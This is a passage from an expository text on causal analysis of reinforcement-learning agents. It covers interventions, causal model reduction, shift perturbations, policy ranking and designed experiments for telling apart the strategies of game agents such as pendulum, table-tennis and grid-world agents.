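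The intervention do(powered_up = 1) would distinguish the greedy agent from the agent that avoids enemies. In the original model, this intervention makes the enemy a target, because its cost is below 9 and the agent now has the power-up. If we also correct the comparison for the enemy, its reward of 9 exceeds the coin's 3, and the greedy agent attacks the enemy first. The other agent still takes the coin and goes to the flag.

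Under the printed equations, the agent instead does nothing. With the enemy as a target, the coin's reward is no longer the highest, and neither is the flag's. The enemy's reward is not higher than itself, so the agent doesn't go to the enemy either, and all four steps of the plan become "finished". The allowed interventions don't reveal this error, which is a reason to try others on a model before trusting it.

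Adding do(powered_up = 1) to the allowed interventions and consolidating the corrected model again gives a plan that is only slightly longer. The agent goes to the following, in this order, and then finishes:

1. the enemy, if do(powered_up = 1) is in force and do(target_enemy = 0) is not
2. the coin, unless do(target_coin = 0) is in force
3. the flag

The intervention do(target_enemy = 0) now has an effect, because there is a situation in which the agent would otherwise attack.

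A third possibility is an agent that plans ahead but gives almost no weight to later rewards. Take the level in which everything is in a row, and suppose this agent multiplies a reward by 0.01 for each step of delay. After collecting the coin, it would value going for the power-up and then the enemy at (1 − 1.1) + 0.01 × (9 − 1.1), or about −0.02, so it would skip the power-up. Given the power-up for free, it would attack the enemy, as the greedy agent does. To distinguish the two agents, we need to change the enemy's reward. If the enemy were worth 1,000 points, the discounted reward would be about 10, and the third agent would go for the power-up.

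| Agent | Plan in the original level | Attacks if it starts with the power-up? | Goes for the power-up if the enemy is worth 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each item alone | coin, flag | yes | no |
| Plans ahead but avoids enemies | coin, flag | no | no |
| Plans ahead but discounts heavily | coin, flag | yes | yes |

The two answers together identify the agent, but neither is enough by itself. Willig and colleagues suggest that a program might extract a causal graph like theirs from observational data, but recordings of ordinary play would not help here, because none of the three agents ever has the power-up.

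The original model has gaps too. It treats targeting the power-up as having it, because it sets powered_up equal to target_powerup. If we apply do(target_powerup = 1) to the corrected model, the agent immediately counts as powered up. It then goes to its targets in order of reward, which puts the enemy first, the coin second and the flag third, and the plan ends before the agent has collected the power-up. The score includes the enemy's 9 points only if the power-up is in the plan, so an agent that starts with the power-up gets no points for attacking the enemy. The model can therefore predict whether a powered-up agent would choose to attack, but not how many points the attack would earn. Predicting both would require a separate variable, at each step of the plan, for whether the agent holds the power-up.

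### Using the procedure on other agents

The simplified model should keep the variables that record decisions, which here are the four steps of the plan. To explain those decisions, it should also keep the variables that determine what counts as worthwhile, such as target_powerup, and leave the rewards as unknown numbers. This makes the equations longer, but they then show which rewards influence which choices. Keeping only the score would have been a poor choice, because its formula, 25 minus the time taken, includes neither the power-up nor the enemy.

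The researcher should choose interventions by first listing rival explanations of the agent's behavior. For each pair of explanations, the researcher looks for an intervention under which the agent would act differently depending on which one is true, and adds it to the allowed set. Forbidding something the agent never does reveals nothing, so the set usually needs interventions that force a situation on the agent or change what it can gain. To keep the consolidated equations short, the set should include only interventions that distinguish explanations somebody takes seriously.

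Willig and colleagues chose the interventions before diagnosing the strategy. But it is hard to list alternatives to an explanation before having one, so it makes sense to consolidate twice. The first version, with few interventions, shows what the agent does, in this case that it takes the coin and goes to the flag. This behavior suggests possible reasons, and the second version includes the interventions that distinguish between them.

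The last step is to compare the agent's rule with the best plan, because a short rule is not necessarily a bad one. In this level, the agent can visit the coin, the power-up and the enemy in any order or leave some out, as long as it gets the power-up before it reaches the enemy and ends at the flag. That leaves nine plans, which are easy to score by hand. With ten optional items and no restrictions on the order, there would be nearly 10 million plans, and the researcher would need a planning program to find the best one.

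The comparison also needs an accurate model of the game, including the parts that don't influence the agent's choices, such as the time taken. Consolidation therefore removes the time along with the score, and the equations for the plan are correct without it. But Willig and colleagues also conclude that a designer could reject this policy without running trials, and to do that the designer would have to know how long it takes to fetch the power-up and fight the enemy.

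## Summarising a policy from perturbed play

The agent in the platform game had rules short enough for a person to simplify by hand. A trained network has no such rules, but a researcher can still run it, interfere with its actions and see how the score changes. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by Armin Kekić, Jan Schneider and colleagues, uses records of such runs to learn a causal model with only two variables, the total reward and a summary of the states and actions that raise or lower it. The method suits actions that are amounts, such as the force on a joint. For games played with buttons, *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) replaces whole actions and ranks the agent's decisions by how much the replacements matter.

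### Adding a shift to every action

At each step, the agent selects an action and the program adds a new, small random number to it before the game carries it out. If the agent chooses a torque of 0.50 and the random number is −0.03, the motor applies 0.47. The agent then reacts to the resulting state as usual. Each addition is a shift intervention, which changes a variable's value but keeps its equation.

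Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve introduced an earlier, linear version of the method in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2023), where they explain why they prefer shifts to interventions of the form do(A = a). If a researcher set every action in a level, the policy would no longer influence anything, and later interventions would hide the effects of earlier ones on the agent's choices. With shifts, the effects of all the interventions reach the score together. The shifts are also random, so they share no common cause with the score, unlike the agent's own choices in recorded play.

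The shifts need to be large enough for their effects to stand out from the ordinary variation between levels, but small enough that the agent still plays in its usual way. Kekić and colleagues tried a range of sizes and used the one at which the average reward was just starting to fall.

### One cause and one target

The detailed model contains every state, action and reward in a level. The researcher chooses the target Y, usually the sum of the rewards. The program learns a function τ that turns all the states and actions into a single number Z, the cause. It also learns a function ω that turns the whole list of shifts into a single shift of Z. The small model has two equations:

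- Z := a normally distributed random number + ω(shifts)
- Y := α × Z + a constant + normally distributed noise

The small model allows no direct interventions on Y, so any effect of the shifts on the score has to go through Z. The program learns the functions by aiming for interventional consistency between the detailed model and the small one:

1. Draw a list of random shifts, one for each action.
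2. Play many levels with this list, while everything else that is random varies as usual.
3. Calculate Z and Y for each level, which gives a joint distribution of the two.
4. Calculate the joint distribution that the small model predicts for the same shifts.
5. Measure the gap between the two distributions.

The consistency loss is the average gap over many lists of shifts, and training adjusts τ, ω and the small model to reduce it. Because the loss is an average, rare situations have little influence on the result.

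### A game with two actions

Suppose an agent chooses two amounts, A and B, independently, and its score is 2A − B plus noise. The learned cause is then Z = 2A − B, and ω is twice the shift in A, minus the shift in B. The table compares this cause with a wrong candidate, 2A.

| Shift in A | Shift in B | Average change in score | Change predicted by 2A − B | Change predicted by 2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
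| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, the shifts cancel because 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. The wrong candidate predicts a rise of 2 there, so its consistency loss is higher and training moves away from it.

Now suppose the agent sees A before it chooses B, and sets B equal to A plus some variation of its own. The score is still 2A − B, so the learned cause stays the same. But a shift of 1 in A now also raises B by 1, so the score rises by only 1. The function ω becomes the shift applied to A minus the shift applied to B, so a shift of 1 in each cancels out. Therefore, τ describes which states and actions make the score high or low, while ω describes how shifting an action changes the score once the agent has reacted.

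A good cause in this sense is not always a good predictor. Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve simulated a ball rolling with friction between two valleys, nudged its speed at every step, and used the valley where it came to rest as the target. The ball's position near the end of the run would predict the outcome best, but the learned cause gave the most weight to the time just before the ball crossed the hump between the valleys, when a nudge could still change the outcome. Similarly, the final screen of a game might predict the score perfectly without showing how the agent earned it.

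### Keeping the cause readable

The linear version gives each variable one weight at each time step, so it can represent "more is better" or "more is worse" but not "the middle is best". A racket can be too high or too low, so table tennis needs more flexible functions. Kekić and colleagues therefore allow τ and ω to be nonlinear, which creates two problems.

The first problem is that their measure of the gap treats both distributions as normal and compares only their means, variances and covariances. A flexible τ can match these figures while giving Z an odd distribution with several peaks. To prevent this, Kekić and colleagues rescale Z to have mean 0 and variance 1, then penalise the area between its cumulative distribution curve and that of a standard normal variable. In tests on small artificial systems, the penalty helped considerably when the shifts were weak compared with the noise,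 and made little difference otherwise.

The second problem is that a neural network would make τ as hard to read as the policy. Kekić and colleagues instead build τ as a sum of contributions, one from each variable at each time step. Each contribution is a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves (Gaussian kernels) spread over the variable's possible values. A researcher can draw the result as one heat map per variable, with time on the horizontal axis and the variable's value on the vertical axis. The colour at each point shows whether that value at that time raises or lowers Z.

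The sum is readable because each contribution depends on only one variable. As a result, the heat maps can show that swinging forward at step 80 is usually bad, but not that it is bad only when the ball is slow.

### When there is only one answer

If several different causes fitted the data equally well, choosing one as the explanation would be arbitrary. Kekić and colleagues prove that an exact solution is unique under these conditions:

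- Every state, action and reward is a function of its causes plus noise, and the shifts are simply added to the states and actions.
- The rewards don't affect the states or actions, and the noise in the rewards is independent of the noise in the states and actions.
- The noise in the states and actions has a distribution whose Fourier transform is never zero. This is true of normal noise but not of uniform noise, and it ensures that averaging over the noise can't hide a difference between two candidate causes.
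- Z has some effect on Y.
- The small model matches the detailed one exactly for every possible list of shifts.

"Unique" here means unique up to scale and an added constant, so 2A − B and 4A − 2B + 7 count as the same cause.

The last condition is demanding because it covers shifts of any size to both the states and the actions, whereas the pendulum and table tennis experiments make only small shifts to the actions. Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve report that even in the linear version, the solution is not unique if some of the variables behind the cause are never shifted. For the nonlinear version, they conjecture that if the shifts leave out a whole range of values, infinitely many causes can reduce the consistency loss to zero. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an exact solution exists.

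The method was tested on ten randomly generated systems, each with nine possible causes and one target, for which the correct answer could be calculated. The consistency loss fell almost to zero, and the learned functions converged to the correct ones. These tests used 10 million lists of shifts per system and large neural networks in place of the readable curves. They are good evidence that the training works when an exact solution exists. Nobody knows whether one exists for a real game, so each finding about a trained agent needs a separate check.

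### Two pendulum policies

In the pendulum task, the agent has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent must build up momentum by swinging it back and forth. The rewards penalise distance from the upright position, speed and, slightly, the use of torque. Kekić and colleagues trained two policies, A and B. They shifted the torque during the first 75 of the 200 steps and used the total reward from the remaining steps as the target.

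For policy A, the heat maps showed two distinct groups of runs. Runs in which the pendulum started at the lower right and swung clockwise had higher rewards than those in which it started at the lower left and swung counterclockwise. The task is left-right symmetric and the starting angles are uniformly random, so the difference must come from the policy.

Kekić and colleagues checked this finding by comparing average rewards for the two starting sides. Their conference slides, *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), report averages of −28.01 for starts on the right and −30.38 for starts on the left, each with a standard error of 0.04. This is strong evidence, because random starting angles make the comparison equivalent to a randomised experiment. The linear version of the method missed the bias and gave unstable weights for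 the first half of the run, where the two groups differ most clearly in how they swing.

According to the learned ω for policy B, more negative torque would raise the reward, especially towards the end. When Kekić and colleagues examined the pendulum's movements, they found that the policy often failed to hold it upright. The pendulum tipped over in the positive direction, and the agent then pushed it the same way through a full turn to bring it back up. A little negative torque at the top would have stopped it from tipping. The linear version also revealed this problem, because in this case less torque was better. The recorded movements fit the explanation well, but adding the negative torque near the top and measuring whether the score rises would test it more directly.

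### A robot that plays table tennis

The second task is a simulation of a robot arm that returns balls to a target on the other side of a table. Eight air-powered muscles move the arm, and each action changes the pressures in them. The only reward comes at the end and depends on how close the ball lands to the target or, if the robot misses the ball, how close the racket came to it.

The heat map for the arm's main swinging joint showed two important regions shortly before the robot usually hits the ball. Rewards were high in runs where the arm was still drawn back and swung forward as the ball arrived, and low in runs where it swung forward too early. The maps for the ball's position showed that the robot had more trouble with balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net.

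Kekić and colleagues checked the findings about the ball by plotting where 400 missed balls had passed the racket. More had passed above it than below, and more on the outer side than on the inner side. This fits the heat maps but is weaker evidence than the check on policy A, because it shows where the racket fell short rather than how often the robot misses each kind of ball. Comparing the miss rates for balls that bounce near the net and balls that bounce further away would test the finding directly. The plot also provides little evidence about the early swings, which a researcher could test by delaying the swing by a few steps and counting the successful returns.

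The two findings also differ in what they show about the policy. The agent chooses when to swing, but balls near the net might be difficult for any player with the same arm. Table tennis has no mirror symmetry that would rule this out.

All of these explanations required a lot of play. For each policy, Kekić and colleagues ran 100 levels for each of 100,000 lists of shifts, or 10 million levels in total. For the pendulum, that is 2 billion steps, about 2,000 times the 1 million used to train each policy. Running that many steps is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a physical robot.

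### Replacing whole actions

A shift makes no sense when the actions are buttons, because "left" plus 0.03 is not an action. Kekić and colleagues suggest shifting the numbers from which the policy calculates its choice, but they leave this untested. Pouget and colleagues instead replace some of the agent's actions with a default, usually "repeat the previous action". Their method has four steps:

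1. Play many levels. On reaching each new state, decide at random whether to use the default there for the rest of the level. In most of their tests, the chance was 20 per cent.
2. Mark each level as a success or a failure, for example by whether the score reached a certain threshold.
3. For each state, count the successes and failures with the agent's own action and with the default.
4. Rank the states using these counts. A state ranks high if the agent tends to succeed when it uses its own action there and to fail when it uses the default.

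The formulas for the fourth step come from software testing, where programmers use them to find the line of code most likely to have caused a bug.

The ranking depends on the default and on the threshold for success. In the small game with the coin and the chest, suppose the default is to take the coin and success means scoring at least 5. The clear chest ranks high, because replacing the key with the coin lowers the score from 8 to 3. The guarded chest doesn't matter, because the agent takes the coin there anyway. Now suppose the default is to buy the key and success means scoring at least 3. The order reverses, because the default lowers the score at a guarded chest from 3 to −1 and changes nothing at a clear one.

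To test their rankings, Pouget and colleagues built "pruned" policies, which use the agent's own actions in the highest-ranked states and the default everywhere else. They then measured how much of the original policy they had to keep to recover 90 per cent of its performance. The table gives some of the results, with figures for a random ranking in the last column.

| Game | States kept (%) | Steps with the agent's own action (%) | The same, for a random ranking (%) |
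|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31 | 22 | 69 |
| Pong | 21 | 42 | 78 |
| Breakout | 10 | 54 | 99 |
| MiniGrid | 49 | 76 | 98 |
| Space Invaders | 30 | 93 | 100 |
| Phoenix | 30 | 97 | 92 |

In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the pruned policy used the default in 78 per cent of steps and still did well. But in 13 of the 17 Atari games in which pruning worked, the agent needed its own actions in at least 84 per cent of steps. The pruned policies for these games kept the agent's own actions in few states, but the agent visited those states often, so the policies were hardly simpler in practice. In six other Atari games, no pruned policy recovered 90 per cent of the performance. One reason is that the agent kept meeting states that the program had never ranked, where it had to use the default. In Boxing, 75 per cent of the states it visited were unranked.

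The choice of default seems to affect some of the results, although Pouget and colleagues conclude that it doesn't affect their findings. When they used random actions as the default, the share of steps that needed the agent's own action rose from 42 to 96 per cent in Pong and from 22 to 61 per cent in CartPole. In three other games, the pruned policies no longer recovered 90 per cent of the performance.

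Some of the rankings are easy to interpret. In MiniGrid, where the agent walks through a gap in a wall to reach a goal, the places where it has to turn ranked above those where it walks straight ahead. In CartPole, the states where the pole was close to falling ranked highest. Pouget and colleagues also compared a good CartPole policy with a poor one and found that the two chose the same action in 80 per cent of the top tenth of states, compared with about 64 per cent overall. Because the policies disagreed more often in lower-ranked states, a search for an agent's weaknesses should include those states too.

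*Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) replaces the counts with a direct estimate of a causal effect. The estimate is the expected reward when the agent uses its own action at one moment, minus the expected reward when it uses a random action instead. In 20 small mazes with lava, this ranking did about as well as the earlier one. Both methods score decisions one at a time, and the paper leaves combinations of decisions to future work.

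### What this can reveal about a greedy strategy

Combinations matter when an agent has a greedy strategy, because preparation helps only together with what follows it. The studies of the pendulum and the robot did not test whether shifts can reveal a better plan that the agent never tries, so the limits below are inferences from how the methods work.

The small model can explain only differences between scores. Policy A's bias was visible because the agent did better in some runs than in others. An agent that ignores a power-up in every level loses about the same number of points each time, so the loss becomes part of the constant in the equation for Y.

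A shift could reveal the loss by pushing the agent into the power-up, but this is unlikely unless the power-up is very close. Suppose an agent runs towards a flag for ten steps, and a power-up lies 0.4 units to the left of its path. The program adds an independent sideways shift at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the agent never corrects its course, its sideways position after ten steps has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √10, or about 0.063. The chance of drifting at least 0.4 units to the left is about one in 8 billion, so we would not expect to see it in 10 million levels. The chance is even smaller if the agent steers back to its path.

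*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem in training. Many agents explore by occasionally replacing their preferred action with a random one, and the time they need to learn can then grow exponentially with the number of states. If a plan needs ten particular moves in a row and the agent makes each by chance one time in ten, it will complete the plan once in 10 billion attempts on average. Independent random changes also rarely produce a complete plan when they are used to explain a policy.

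A different type of shift would help in the flag example. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) shows that random steps explore more widely when each resembles the one before. If the program used the same sideways shift for all ten steps, the agent's final position would have a standard deviation of 0.2, and about one run in 44 would drift far enough to the left. The shifts could also come from a second network. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* trains such a network to find the small disturbances that do the most damage in each state.

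A researcher could reverse the aim of *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) by training the second network to find disturbances that raise the score. However, that network might fail to find a long plan for the same reasons the agent does.

Replacing whole actions can take an agent further from its usual path. In the platform game, the greedy agent only needs to be made to fetch the power-up, because it already attacks the enemy once it has the power-up. If the default action fetched the power-up, the agent would do better with the default than with its own choice. That state would then fall near the bottom of the ranking, which places states higher when the agent's own action is better than the default. A researcher looking for missed opportunities should therefore read the list from both ends. However, if the default were "repeat the previous action", the agent would run past the power-up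 and the state would seem unimportant.

In *RICE*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) use disturbances to improve agents that have stopped learning. They train a second network to replace as many of the agent's actions as possible with random ones while keeping the reward high, and treat the steps it leaves unchanged as critical. They then resume training from a mixture of these critical states and ordinary starting positions, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. This improved agents more than earlier methods did in four simulated robot tasks and four applications, including self-driving. But their theoretical guarantee assumes that the original agent visits every state the best policy would. An agent that never picks up the power-up doesn't meet this condition, because it never reaches a state in which it has one.

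## Testing a suspected strategy by changing the game

Random disturbances rarely put an agent in a situation it avoids, such as holding a power-up. A researcher who suspects a particular strategy can create that situation directly. As with the platform-game agent, the change should be one for which competing explanations of the agent's play predict different responses.

### From two accounts to one experiment

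Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, turned this idea into a procedure. An analyst starts with a trained agent and no knowledge of its training. A simulator runs the agent in small grid worlds, where one random seed fixes every chance event, so the analyst can rewind a run, change one thing and let the agent continue. After exploring the agent's behavior, the analyst picks a few variables, such as the type of floor and the end of the maze that the agent reaches, and draws a causal graph of them. The analyst then estimates the probabilities from simulated runs, usually 1,000 of them. A program uses these to answer queries such as "how likely is the agent to go left under do(reward = left)?", and the analyst can check the answers in the simulator.

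In one experiment, two agents in a corridor, blue and red, each step left or right at the same moment. One leads by choosing at random, and the other copies it, except that it acts randomly 10 per cent of the time. The analyst has to find out which agent leads. Ordinary play is equally likely whether blue or red leads, so the probability that blue leads stays at 0.5 after any observed pair of steps.

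The analyst therefore forces red to step left. If red is the leader, blue will usually go left too, but if blue is the leader, the forced step has no effect on blue's choice. When blue goes right, the probability that blue leads rises to 0.823. When blue goes left, it falls only to 0.361, because a leader would go left half the time anyway. One forced step isn't conclusive, but repeating the test adds evidence. If blue also went the opposite way from red on a second forced step, the probability that blue leads would be about 0.96.

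### When a cue and the goal coincide

A more common puzzle is an agent that succeeds for the wrong reason. Déletang and colleagues built a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end and a floor of either grass or sand. In ordinary levels, the type of floor always indicates which side the pill is on. They trained agent A only on these levels and agent B on all four combinations of floor and side. Both agents find the pill in nearly every ordinary level, so either could be heading for the pill or using the floor to choose a side. Moving the pill without changing the floor distinguishes these explanations.

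| What the agent does | Agent A (%) | Agent B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill is on the left, in ordinary levels | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Goes left under do(pill = left) | 53.6 | 99.6 |
| Goes right under do(pill = right) | 47.3 | 99.6 |
| Goes left under do(floor = grass) | 99.6 | 51.5 |
| Goes right under do(floor = sand) | 98.7 | 49.7 |

Agent A goes by the floor and agent B by the pill. (The description of agent A's training pairs sand with left, whereas the results pair grass with left. One of them must have the labels the wrong way round, but agent A follows the floor in either case.)

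The figure of 53.6 per cent comes from an adjustment formula:

P(left | do(pill = left)) = P(left | pill left, grass) × P(grass) + P(left | pill left, sand) × P(sand)

For an agent that always goes left on grass and right on sand, this is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. One of the two combinations never occurs in ordinary levels, so the analyst has to create it to estimate both conditional probabilities.

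Moving the pill shows that something else guides agent A, but doesn't identify it. Here the floor was an obvious candidate, and the experimenters had deliberately made it a misleading cue. Déletang and colleagues warn that identifying such a cue can be much harder than discovering that one exists.

Agents can also produce cues for themselves. In another T-maze, a tile at the start indicates the correct end, but the agent sees only one square around itself, so it soon loses sight of the tile. It could remember the tile, or it could walk to one wall if the tile is grass and to the other if it is sand, then follow that wall. In the second strategy, the agent uses its own location as the cue, much like the agents in Suau and colleagues' maze that relied on theirs. Both strategies reach the correct end by the same path.

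Déletang and colleagues let each agent take three steps and then pushed it to the opposite wall. An agent with internal memory still reached the correct end in 99.6 per cent of runs. With grass, the success rate of an agent without memory fell from 99.0 per cent in undisturbed runs to 10.7 per cent after the push. With sand, it fell from 97.7 to 0.4 per cent. The second agent was a good comparison because its network could not store the tile, so its results show how a wall-following agent performs under this test.

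### Narrow practice, habits and single observations

An agent can also fail in an altered game simply because the game is unfamiliar. In a square room with one reward, Déletang and colleagues trained one agent with the reward placed anywhere and another with the reward only in the southern quarter. Both agents succeeded nearly every time when the reward was in the south. When the analyst moved it elsewhere, the first agent's success rate barely changed, while the second's fell to 71.1 per cent in the west, 50.7 per cent in the east and 23.0 per cent in the north.

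Déletang and colleagues say that performance decays with distance from the south. That fits the result in the north, but not the difference between west and east, which are equally far from the south. The experiment shows where the agent fails, but not whether it overlooks the reward, misjudges the route or does something else. Any test for a strategy that involves changing the game has the same ambiguity, since a strange response may come from a lack of practice.

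Their key-and-door room comes closest of the six to testing preparation. The agent starts in a room with a key, and the reward is behind a door that is sometimes closed. Agent A trained with open and closed doors, and agent B with closed doors only. Both get the reward in almost every level. Each agent may fetch the key because the door is closed, or it may fetch the key whether or not the door is closed.

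| Quantity | Agent A (%) | Agent B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the key under do(door = closed) | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Fetches the key under do(door = open) | 51.3 | 99.6 |
| Gets the reward under do(key = yes) | 97.9 | 99.3 |
| Gets the reward under do(key = no) | 49.7 | 33.4 |

The state of the door influences agent A but not agent B. Agent B fetches the key out of habit, and this happens to lead to a reward, so an agent that reliably prepares for a later reward may not be planning. Agent A still fetches the key in about half the levels with an open door, perhaps because the key is sometimes on its way, although it is described as fetching the key only when the door is closed.

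Déletang and colleagues also calculate the door's effect on the reward through the key, by chaining the probabilities in the table. For agent A, closing the door raises the calculated probability of reward by about 0.234, from 0.744 to 0.978. This is a sign that the causal route exists, but it is a poor estimate of what closing the door does. The calculation averages the key's value over open and closed doors, even though an open door makes the key unnecessary. Agent A actually gets the reward in 99.5 per cent of the levels with an open door, rather than the calculated 74.4 per cent.

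In the remaining experiment, the analyst sees an agent only once and cannot rerun it. The agent takes a red pill rather than a green one in the room whose gate is open, and the analyst asks what it would have done if the other gate had been open. Déletang and colleagues trained two reference agents, one to seek red pills and one to seek green, and assumed that the observed agent was equally likely to be either type. Given the single observation, the probability that it is a red-seeker is 0.996, and the probability that it would have taken the red pill in the other room is 0.992. This confidence depends almost entirely on the assumption that there are only two types. If a third type took whichever pill was nearer, one observation would not be enough to be this confident.

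In all six experiments, the experimenters knew the right answer because they had built or trained the agents to behave that way. The results are strong evidence that a well-chosen change to the game exposes a known difference. For an unknown agent, a person still has to think of the right hypothesis, and Déletang and colleagues say it is unclear how to automate this.

### Changing the consequences of an action

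Moving a pill changes what the agent sees, but a more searching test keeps the scene the same and changes the effects of the agent's actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of change to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change shape for a wider pipe.

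In their example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will go left. It will also learn to go left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the probability of slipping rises to 0.75.

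A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from the means to it. The experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up, then changes the ice. If the mouse still adjusts its choice, it values the position itself. Otherwise, it valued the position only as a way to get cheese.

Whether an agent has had time to learn matters a great deal for trained networks. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before the policy is settled from changes made afterwards. The agent can adapt only to the first kind. By their definition, a network with frozen parameters is generally not an agent, since it keeps the same policy when the effects of its actions change. The training process is an agent, because training in the altered game would produce a different policy.

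With a fixed policy, the researcher can make changes that the agent observes and see which of them alter its moves. This needs no retraining, and all of Déletang and colleagues' tests are of this kind. To find out whether the policy would have been different if the game had worked differently, the researcher has to train new agents in the altered game, preferably several, since two training runs can turn out differently by chance. The researcher then learns about the process that produced the policy, but nothing more about what the existing network computes.

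The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same agent. Agent B fetches the key even when the door is open and the key is useless, as if it valued keys for their own sake. If its trainers had used only open doors, training would presumably have produced an agent that ignores the key. Agent B learned to fetch the key because doing so was useful during training, but the trained policy now does it out of fixed habit.

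A network with a memory, trained on games whose rules vary, may work out the current rules during play and adjust to them without any change to its parameters. Such an agent needs a few tries in the altered game before the researcher judges it.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals if agents respond optimally to every change. But real training often misses the best policy. When an agent's strategy stays the same after a change, a researcher can't tell from its behavior whether training failed to find a better strategy or the agent had no reason to adopt one. The results also depend on the choice of variables. If a researcher leaves the cheese out of the model, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the mouse's goal.

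### Agents that switch strategy

A test can also mislead when an agent has more than one strategy. In a game of tag, a player runs towards the opponent while chasing and away while fleeing. If the player spends equal time on each, the opponent's position may seem to have no effect on the player's direction when averaged over the whole game, even though it determines that direction at every moment.

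Willig, Tobiasch and colleagues (2024), in *Systems with Switching Causal Relations*, use tag to introduce meta-causal states. These sort the moments of a game by the type of causal relation in force. The causal graph is the same throughout, with an arrow from each player to the other, but the type of each arrow switches between "chasing" and "escaping". Player A is chasing player B if

velocity of A · (position of B − position of A) > 0.

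The dot is a dot product, which multiplies the horizontal parts, multiplies the vertical parts and adds the results. Suppose A is at (0, 0) and B is at (3, 4). If A moves one unit to the right, the product is 1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 3, so A is chasing. If A moves one unit to the left, the product is −3, so A is fleeing.

The rule suits an open field, but in a real game a chaser that has to run round a wall moves away from its target for a while, and a cornered player may dash past the chaser. Looking at several steps together would be safer. Willig and colleagues offer tag as an idealised illustration and report no test on recorded games.

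Once the moments are labelled, a researcher can test each strategy separately and then test the switch between them, for example by swapping the roles halfway through a game while both players stay where they are. These tests don't require retraining, because a policy that chases in one role and flees in the other is still a single fixed equation with a condition for the role.

Labelling is much harder when nobody knows how many strategies there are. Willig and colleagues tried to recover the number from unlabelled data, using artificial data sets with two variables. Each data set mixed points from one to four straight-line relations, with 500 points from each and some random noise. Their program guesses a set of lines, assigns the points to them, refits the lines and repeats this from many starting guesses. It accepts a number of lines only if the leftover errors have the expected distribution,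 and otherwise gives no answer. These are the results for 100 data sets of each kind:

| True number of relations | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 17 | 2 |
| 2 | 54 | 5 | 41 |
| 3 | 22 | 10 | 68 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 92 |

With four relations, the program nearly always returns no answer. The 17 errors in the top row are more worrying for the study of agents, because the program found two or more relations where only one existed. The equivalent mistake with an agent would be to conclude that it switches strategy when it doesn't. Real play would be harder still, because it involves many variables and few linear relations. Willig and colleagues leave the extension to full causal graphs for later work.

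### Letting a program choose the experiment

In the experiments so far, a person has found the change to the game for which two accounts predict different behavior. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019) use a program to find it. They want to learn what each of an agent's actions requires and what it does, in terms the user supplies, such as "the package is in the truck". Before an action, each such fact might have to be true, have to be false, or not matter, and the action's effect on that fact also has three possibilities. With only two actions and five facts, there are about 280 million possible models.

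The program takes two candidate models that differ in one detail and uses a planning algorithm to find a sequence of actions for which they predict different results. It has the agent carry out the sequence in a simulator and discards any candidate whose prediction was wrong. For example, to test whether loading a package removes it from the ground, the program can ask the agent to load the same package twice. The agent completes only the first load, which rules out the model in which the package stays on the ground. Because the candidates leave most details unspecified, rejecting one also rejects every more detailed model built on it. The program needed between 17 and 535 queries in ten standard planning problems.

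*Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) explains why such models count as causal. If a delivery robot has only handled blue crates, a program that learns from the robot's records may conclude that crates have to be blue. A program that chooses its own starting situations can give the robot a crate of another colour and find that the robot still delivers it.

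Actions with uncertain results need repeated trials. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extends the method to such actions and tests it on five simulated agents, including a café robot. On the four agents that allowed a comparison, the new program needed at most 4 per cent of the samples that an earlier method used to reach its best accuracy. The program still needs a simulator, the names of the agent's actions and a vocabulary that covers everything relevant.

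These methods show what an agent can do when told to, but not what it prefers, so a greedy agent and a farsighted one with the same abilities would give the same answers to every query. The assessment is still useful before a test for greed because it can confirm that the agent is able to pick up a key and open a chest. The method of choosing queries should also work for the greed test if the program searches for starting levels instead of action sequences and the agent then plays by its own policy, though none of these three papers tries this.

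### A test for greed

Déletang and colleagues varied the door in their key-and-door room but not the size of the reward, so what follows is a design and not a result. Take the small game with the coin and the chest, keep every chest clear of guards, and display all the values on the screen. The coin still pays 3, but the key now pays an adjustable amount k (originally −1) and the chest an adjustable prize P (originally 9). An agent with discount factor g takes the key if

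k + gP > 3.

For an agent with a greedy strategy, g is 0.

The first test varies the prize while the coin stays at 3 and the key at −1. An agent with g = 0.9 switches from the coin to the key once the prize exceeds about 4.4, and one with g = 0.1 switches once it exceeds 40. The greedy agent never switches, just as the platform-game agent would ignore the power-up no matter how much the enemy was worth.

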